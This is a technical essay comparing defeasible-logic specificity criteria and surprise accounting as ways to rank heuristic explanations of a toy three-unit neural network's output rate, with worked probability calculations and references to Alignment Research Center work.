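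An explanation could match the accuracy of sampling by simply stating the answer. To prevent this, the center requires a single explanation to work, on average, for many randomly chosen versions of the question. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

### Three estimates for one small network

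Consider a network with three independent inputs, x1, x2 and x3, which equal 1 with probability 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 and are otherwise 0. It has three hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output:

- h1 fires if x1 or x2 is 1.
- h2 fires if x1 or x3 is 1.
- h3 fires if x2 or x3 is 1.

The output fires if all three hidden units fire, which happens exactly when at least two inputs are 1. The probability that x1 and x2 are both 1 is 1/4. The probability that only x1 and x3 are 1 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16, and the probability that only x2 and x3 are 1 is the same. The true rate is therefore 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8, or 0.375.

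A large network has too many inputs to list in this way, so suppose that we work out only some of the relations between the hidden units. A unit stays off only if both of its inputs are 0, so the separate rates are:

- h1: 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4
- h2: 1 − 1/2 × 3/4 = 5/8
- h3: 1 − 1/2 × 3/4 = 5/8

**Explanation A** presumes that all three units are independent and multiplies their rates: 3/4 × 5/8 × 5/8 = 75/256, or about 0.293.

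The other two explanations each use the joint table of one pair of units:

| Pair | Both fire | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 9/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| h2 and h3 | 7/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |

**Explanation B** uses the first row. Both h1 and h2 fire if x1 is 1, or if x1 is 0 and the other two inputs are 1, which has probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 9/16. Presuming that h3 is independent of this pair then gives 9/16 × 5/8 = 45/128, or about 0.352.

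**Explanation C** uses the second row. Both h2 and h3 fire if x3 is 1, or if x3 is 0 and the other two inputs are both 1, so the probability that both fire is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/16. If h1 is presumed independent of this pair, the probability that all three fire is 7/16 × 3/4 = 21/64, or about 0.328.

All three estimates are too low because units that share an input tend to fire together. Turning an input on can never turn a hidden unit off, so none of the estimates could be too high, whatever the input rates. Someone could therefore predict the direction of the error without knowing the true rate, which is the kind of fault the 2024 requirement is meant to exclude.

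### What conflict means here

These explanations are defeasible arguments. We can treat the input rates as facts, and the wiring and the laws of probability as general rules. The default is to presume that events are independent unless someone has shown a relation between them. A uses this default twice, first to multiply the rates of h1 and h2 and then to bring in h3, while B and C use it once each. The intermediate claims are the rates of single units and the joint tables. They follow strictly from the facts and general rules, unlike the claim that Fred, the university student, is an adult, so only the presumptions of independence can fail.

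Two such explanations conflict most obviously when they give different numbers for the same quantity, as B and C do when they put the output's rate at 45/128 and 21/64. B and C also conflict in their presumptions. B presumes that h3 is independent of the other two units, which would make h2 and h3 fire together at a rate of 25/64, but C's table shows a rate of 28/64. C presumes that h1 is independent of the other two, which would make h1 and h2 fire together at a rate of 15/32, but B's table shows a rate of 18/32. Each explanation therefore contains a proven claim that refutes the other's presumption. Between A and B, only B does, because its table refutes a presumption of A, while A contains no proven claim that contradicts B.

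Two explanations can also conflict when they give the same estimate. Suppose we use the joint table of h1 and h3 and presume that h2 is independent. These two units also fire together at a rate of 9/16, so the estimate is 9/16 × 5/8 = 45/128, the same as B's. If x1 is then stuck at 0, the output fires at a rate of 1/8, and only if x2 and x3 are both 1. B's method gives 1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64, while the alternative gives 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, which is correct. The difference matters to someone who wants to know why the output fires or what would happen if the inputs changed, as in the case of the camera, but not to someone who wants only the original rate.

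### Combining instead of choosing

Defeasible logics mostly try to decide which of two conflicting arguments prevails. Christiano and colleagues would prefer an estimate that uses the information in both. One of their examples is to estimate the total weight of all round trips that visit each point of a network once. One estimate uses the links leading out of each point, another uses the links leading in, and the two can differ in sign. When all the weights are positive, Christiano and colleagues combine the two estimates by presuming independence again. The combined estimate was often better than either, but for some kinds of network it was much worse than the crudest estimate until they noticed another relation and corrected for it.

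We can combine B and C in a similar way by presuming that h1 and h3 are unrelated once we know whether h2 fires. This gives 9/16 × 7/16 ÷ 5/8 = 63/160, or about 0.394. Cumulant propagation instead pools the relations that the two explanations track:

1. Start with A's estimate, 75/256.
2. Add 15/256 for the relation between h1 and h2. Their covariance is 9/16 − 15/32 = 3/32, which we multiply by h3's rate of 5/8.
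3. Add 9/256 for the relation between h2 and h3. Their covariance is 7/16 − 25/64 = 3/64, which we multiply by h1's rate of 3/4.

The total is 99/256, or about 0.387. Both combined estimates are slightly too high, but they are closer to the true rate of 0.375 than A, B or C.

Adding the missing relation between h1 and h3 raises the estimate by another 15/256 to 114/256, or about 0.445, which is further from the truth than either B or C alone. Christiano and colleagues warned that valid arguments can make an estimate worse, and here every relation we added was correct. The error comes from ignoring how all three units vary together. Accounting for that would lower the estimate by 18/256, to exactly 3/8.

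## Which comparison could rank two such explanations?

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues wrote that no formal framework existed for representing or validating heuristic arguments. No work published since then seems to rank heuristic explanations by specificity, so the translation below is only an illustration.

The small network has three hidden units, and its output fires 37.5% of the time. Explanation A uses only the separate rates of the hidden units and gives an estimate of 29.3%. B also uses the joint table of h1 and h2, which gives 35.2%, and C instead adds the joint table of h2 and h3, which gives 32.8%.

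### Turning the explanations into rules

The translation has a single fact, W, which states the network's weights and the distribution of its inputs. Three general rules hold for every network under consideration:

- The output fires exactly when all three hidden units fire.
- The output has only one rate.
- The joint table of two units fixes their separate rates.

Each explanation's presumption of independence becomes a default:

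- **A:** If h1, h2 and h3 have these separate rates, the output normally fires at a rate of 75/256.
- **B:** If h1 and h2 have this joint table and h3 has this rate, the output normally fires at a rate of 45/128.
- **C:** If h2 and h3 have this joint table and h1 has this rate, the output normally fires at a rate of 21/64.

A presumes independence twice, but one default can cover both steps.

We also need rules that lead from W to the tables and rates. In the exact version, we calculate the tables and rates exactly, so the rules are strict, such as "a network with these weights and inputs has this joint table". In a deep network, the tables for later layers will usually be estimates that rest on earlier presumptions of independence. In this estimated version, the rules are defaults, which belong to the explanations that use them.

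### A loses, but B and C are incomparable

Under the criteria of Poole, Simari and Loui, and DeLP, B is strictly more specific than A. If we suppose only the joint table for h1 and h2 and the rate for h3, both arguments reach their estimates, because the table also fixes the separate rates of h1 and h2 that A needs. But if we suppose only the three separate rates, only A reaches its estimate. By the same reasoning, C is strictly more specific than A.

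B and C are incomparable. The table for h1 and h2 does not determine the table for h2 and h3, or vice versa, so each explanation has an activation set that does not activate the other. DeLP therefore rejects A but does not choose between B and C, even though B is closer to the true rate. The rules don't show which relation matters more. We would need the numbers in the tables to find out, but these criteria treat each table as a single statement.

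All of this holds in both versions. CP1, Wirth and Stolzenburg's corrected relation, gives the same results in the exact version, where the tables and rates are established. In the estimated version, W is the only established statement, and it activates all three explanations, so CP1 ranks them as equally specific. This would be a serious limitation for deep networks, where most intermediate claims are estimates. CP1 could not distinguish an explanation that tracks a thousand relations from one that tracks none if both start from the same weights.

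Conditional entailment gives the same preferences as the older criteria in both versions. Neither B's default nor C's can apply without breaking A's, so A's must rank below both. But the defaults of B and C tolerate each other, since a network can have either joint table without the other. We can therefore conclude only that the output's rate is 45/128 or 21/64. This conclusion is false, because the true rate is 48/128. A priority order cannot correct the error, since it can only choose among the estimates supplied.

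Giving each estimate a margin of error might avoid this. Lukasiewicz extended conditional entailment to defaults that place a probability within an interval. In one of his examples, between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, and at most 99% of magpies do. The default about magpies is more specific but rules out very little. Since the two defaults are compatible, both apply, and we conclude that a magpie chirps with a probability between 70% and 80%.

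For the network, this makes things worse. Suppose we allow each estimate a margin of five percentage points:

| Explanation | Interval | Contains the true rate of 37.5%? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24.3% to 34.3% | no |
| B | 30.2% to 40.2% | yes |
| C | 27.8% to 37.8% | yes |

The three intervals overlap, so the defaults no longer conflict and all of them apply. Together they imply that the rate lies between 30.2% and 34.3%, which excludes the true rate. B and C alone would have given an interval that includes it. Specificity removed A when the estimates were exact numbers, but it applies only when defaults conflict, and the margins hide the conflict.

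### Using more tables

An explanation can also use several tables. Pooling the relations from B and C gives an estimate of 38.7%, and adding the relation between h1 and h3 gives 44.5%. If we write each estimate as a default whose condition lists the tables it uses, the three-table explanation is strictly more specific than the two-table explanation, which is strictly more specific than either B or C. CP1 gives the same ordering in the exact version.

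The estimate gets closer to the truth with each step up this ranking from A to B or C, and then to two tables, but the last step, to three tables, takes it further away. Explanations that use more information rank higher on specificity, but the criterion doesn't take into account that the three-table explanation leaves out how all three units vary together.

### Are the weights a fact or a general rule?

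Poole separated facts from general rules by asking which suppositions are worth making. Someone who studies a single trained network may not care what would happen if its weights were different, so it seems natural for them to treat W as a general rule. The earlier definition of generalized specificity did not allow this, but Wirth and Stolzenburg do, because their general rules can include unconditional statements.

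But if W is a general rule, every argument comparison ends in a tie, because the general rules then supply everything that A, B and C need, and even the empty set activates all three. Conditional entailment no longer has an admissible priority order. In the exact version, every world now contains the joint tables as well as the separate rates. Applying either A's default or B's therefore breaks the other, so each would have to rank below the other. The estimated version leads to a similar circle that also involves the defaults for the tables.

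A compromise would be to treat the wiring as a general rule and only the input rates as facts, as seemed natural when we first described these explanations as defeasible arguments. This fails too, for a less obvious reason. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the three inputs are 0. A hidden unit stays off only if both of its inputs are 0, so the separate rates tell us that

ab = 1/4, ac = 3/8 and bc = 3/8.

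These equations have only one positive solution, a = 1/2, b = 1/2 and c = 3/4. Anyone who knows the wiring and the separate rates can therefore work out the input rates and then every joint table. If the general rules include this algebra, the separate rates activate B and C as well as A, and all three explanations are equally specific again.

To rank the explanations, we therefore have to compare networks with different weights, including some with the same separate rates but different joint tables. This is reasonable because B is better than A in that it would capture a relation between h1 and h2 that A would miss, and we can see this advantage only if the relation could have been different. The Alignment Research Center relies on a similar idea when it requires an explanation to work across many randomly chosen versions of a question. But we can't determine from a particular network which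 of its features to vary, and the ranking depends on that choice.

### A crude guess that beats the calculation

We can add a fourth explanation, E, which consists of the single default that a network with exactly these weights and inputs normally has an output that fires half the time. E is off by 12.5 percentage points, more than any of the other explanations, and it mentions the weights but makes no other use of them.

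The older criteria nevertheless prefer E to B. In each version, W activates both E and B, while the table for h1 and h2, combined with h3's rate, activates only B. The estimated version has the same structure as the example of Fred, the university student, where a direct default from "student" to "unemployed" beats a chain that passes through "adult". Conditional entailment also selects E, because it guarantees that a default's conclusion follows when its condition is all we know. Conditional entailment therefore implies that the output fires half the time.

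CP1 ties E with B in the estimated version, since both start from W. The CP1 paper's objection to penalizing intermediate claims looks much stronger here than it did in Fred's case. B's intermediate claims make it a better explanation, so a criterion that counts them against B favours explanations that took less work.

However, CP1 still has the problem in the exact version, where exact tables replace B's estimated ones. The tables and rates are then established, so CP1 also counts the activation set that leaves out W, and B loses to E instead of tying with it.

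Now suppose we rewrite E's condition as "is a network of this kind" and add a general rule that W implies this description. The estimate is the same, and E still applies to our network. The table shows which explanation each method prefers before and after this change, along with the earlier results.

| Comparison | Older criteria and conditional entailment | CP1, exact version | CP1, estimated version |
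|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B | tie |
| A and C | C | C | tie |
| B and C | undecided | undecided | tie |
| B and E | E | E | tie |
| B and E, rewritten | undecided | undecided | B |

In the estimated version, CP1 now ranks B above E, because the established description "is a network of this kind" activates only E, while W activates both. The older criteria don't rank them, because they also count the supposition about the table and h3's rate, which activates only B. Conditional entailment doesn't rank them either, because the defaults of B and E now tolerate each other.

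The result changes again if we add the general rule that anything with a joint table for h1 and h2 is a network with suitable hidden units. Every activation set of B then also activates E, but "is a network with suitable hidden units" still activates only E. This makes B strictly more specific than E under all the argument comparisons, in both versions, and conditional entailment selects B's estimate. Someone writing the translation could easily leave this rule out because it is so obvious.

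So the same guess can win, tie, lose or be incomparable, depending on how we word its condition and which obvious rules we remember to include. Specificity treats the condition of a default as stating what the default is based on. "Students are normally unemployed" should override a default about adults because we assume its author knew something about students. The original wording of E leads us to assume the same about these particular weights, but E isn't based on any knowledge of them. A workable translation would have to limit each condition to information that the presumption uses. The methods described so far can't enforce that limit, because they have no information about how a default was arrived at.

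### When the exact rate is known

Suppose we record the exact rate, 3/8, as a strict rule about any network with these weights and inputs. Since the output has only one rate, the conclusions of A, B, C and E contradict what the facts and general rules prove. DeLP's consistency requirement therefore excludes all four, which leaves nothing to compare.

That is the right result, since nobody needs an estimate of a known rate. But the requirement can also exclude estimates we still need. If we split A's default into two steps, the first presumes that h1 and h2 are independent. In the exact version, their joint table refutes this, so A is no longer a DeLP argument. The tables of B and C also refute each other's presumptions, so if we stated everything B and C presume, we would have no estimate left. The explanations remain arguments only because their defaults leave these consequences unstated.

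Logic is hard to apply here because it doesn't distinguish between what follows from the facts and what somebody has worked out. W determines the exact rate whether or not anyone has calculated it, and heuristic explanations are useful precisely when nobody can. The translation can therefore include only the strict rules for calculations already carried out, so it changes with each new calculation.

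Wirth and Stolzenburg don't require consistency because, they argue, contradictory arguments often occur in practice. Under CP1, A, B, C and E would remain arguments, but the exact rate would rank strictly above them because it is established. Generalized specificity without the consistency requirement would do worse, because E, the crude guess, would tie with the correct answer. W is E's only activation set, and W also yields the exact rate by strict rules.

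### Choosing among many explanations

A large network could have thousands of candidate explanations. If the comparison is transitive, a program can go through them once, keeping one explanation and replacing it whenever it finds a strictly more specific one. No other candidate is strictly more specific than the final explanation. By transitivity, any such candidate would also have been more specific than the explanation held when the program reached it, and would have replaced it. With 1,000 candidates, this takes 999 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 499,500.

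Poole's criterion and the later versions used by Simari and Loui and in DeLP are not transitive, so this shortcut can fail. Suppose that a second output fires when the first output fires and a coin lands heads. Consider three arguments in the exact version:

- **Two-table argument:** From both joint tables, we presume that the first output fires at a rate of 99/256. Presuming that the coin is unrelated to the network, the second output fires at 99/512.
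- **One-table argument:** From the table for h1 and h2 and the rate of h3, we presume that the first output fires at 45/128, which is more than 3/10.
- **No-table argument:** From the three separate rates, we presume that the second output fires at 75/512.

The two-table argument is strictly more specific than the one-table argument. The two tables activate both arguments, and the claim that the first output fires at a rate of 99/256 implies by arithmetic alone that it fires at a rate above 3/10. The one-table argument is strictly more specific than the no-table argument because its table fixes the separate rates.

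But the two-table and no-table arguments, which disagree about the second output, are incomparable. The supposition that the first output fires at 99/256 alone activates the two-table argument but not the no-table argument. DeLP would therefore leave the second output's rate undecided, even though one argument uses both tables and the other uses neither.

Suppose the program reaches the no-table argument first, then the two-table argument, then the one-table argument. It keeps the no-table argument when it reaches the two-table argument, because the two are incomparable, and then replaces it with the one-table argument. It ends with an argument less specific than the two-table argument, which it would have kept had it reached that one first. CP1 avoids this because the first output's rate is only presumed, so the rate does not count as an activation set. In the exact version, CP1 ranks the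 two-table argument above both of the others.

This kind of failure is less of a threat when every explanation gives an exact rate for the same output. In the example, an intermediate claim of the two-table argument implies the conclusion of the one-table argument. If the two conclusions were different exact rates for the same output, the two-table argument would contradict itself. The threat arises when a collection also includes explanations that give bounds or concern different outputs, as a collection for a large network probably would.

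### Ranking by surprise instead

Surprise accounting scores each explanation by adding the bits it uses to the bits of surprise that remain. Because each score is a single number, any two explanations can be compared and the ranking is transitive.

To apply it here, suppose that we observe 1,000 outputs, of which 375 fire. If an explanation estimates the rate as p, the surprise that remains is

−375 log₂ p − 625 log₂(1 − p).

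We also have to decide how many bits to count for the explanation. The Alignment Research Center notes that total surprise is very similar to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for statistical models that penalizes each parameter. With 1,000 observations, the penalty is half of log₂ 1,000, or about 5 bits per parameter. The table counts this amount for each relation between hidden units that an explanation tracks, and nothing for the separate rates. This choice is rough, because we calculate the relations from the weights and do not fit them to the outputs.

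| Explanation | Relations tracked | Estimated rate | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 50.0% | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 |
| A | 0 | 29.3% | 976.8 | 976.8 |
| B | 1 | 35.2% | 956.2 | 961.1 |
| C | 1 | 32.8% | 961.5 | 966.4 |
| Two tables | 2 | 38.7% | 954.9 | 964.8 |
| Three tables | 3 | 44.5% | 969.1 | 984.0 |

Surprise accounting ranks B above C, which none of the specificity criteria can do. It ranks E last however we word E's condition, because treating each output as a coin toss is the same as having no explanation. Even if we counted 5 bits for each separate rate, B would stay well ahead of E. Surprise accounting also ranks the three-table explanation below the two-table one, because the three-table explanation uses more bits and leaves more surprise.

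However, the ranking depends on how much data we have. With only 80 outputs, of which 30 fire, tracking a relation takes about 3.2 bits, but B leaves only 1.7 fewer bits of surprise than A, so A has the lowest total. For prediction, it is sensible to penalize complicated explanations that rest on little data. But the network has not changed, and B still contains a proven relation that refutes one of A's presumptions, so specificity ranks B above A however many outputs we observe.

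Surprise accounting can also mislead a search for better explanations. Suppose a program adds one relation at a time and keeps it only if the total falls. It will never go from the two-table explanation to the three-table one, no matter how much data it has. Yet adding the relation among all three units to the three-table explanation gives exactly 3/8. Specificity ranks the three-table explanation above the two-table one, and the full joint table of all three units above both, so a program that followed it would pass through the bad estimate and reach the correct one. The Alignment Research Center proposes adjusting all of an explanation's parameters together by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the total. That might avoid this problem, but gradient descent can also get stuck.

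The center's later work also relies on a score. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* suggests treating an explanation as a statistical model of the network's internal activations, the values its units take. One could, for example, fit a bell-shaped distribution to each layer in turn, although this would be too simple to explain everything networks do. Finding an explanation then means finding the model that does best on some numerical measure. This makes the search easier to automate, but the comparison no longer depends on whether one explanation's claims refute another's presumptions.

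That matters most for outputs that are too rare to observe. *Heuristic explanations*, an overview of this research, describes estimating the probability of such outputs as one of the research's intended uses. Suppose that one explanation estimates a catastrophic output's rate as 10⁻¹⁸ by presuming that three conditions are independent, and another estimates it as 10⁻⁹ because it tracks a relation between them. If we run the network a million times and the output never occurs, the explanation with the higher estimate leaves only about 0.001 bits more surprise than the other. Tracking the relation adds far more bits than that to an explanation, so surprise accounting would favour the explanation that ignores it. If the rules include the relation and what it implies about the separate rates, specificity would favour the explanation that tracks it, without any observation of the output.
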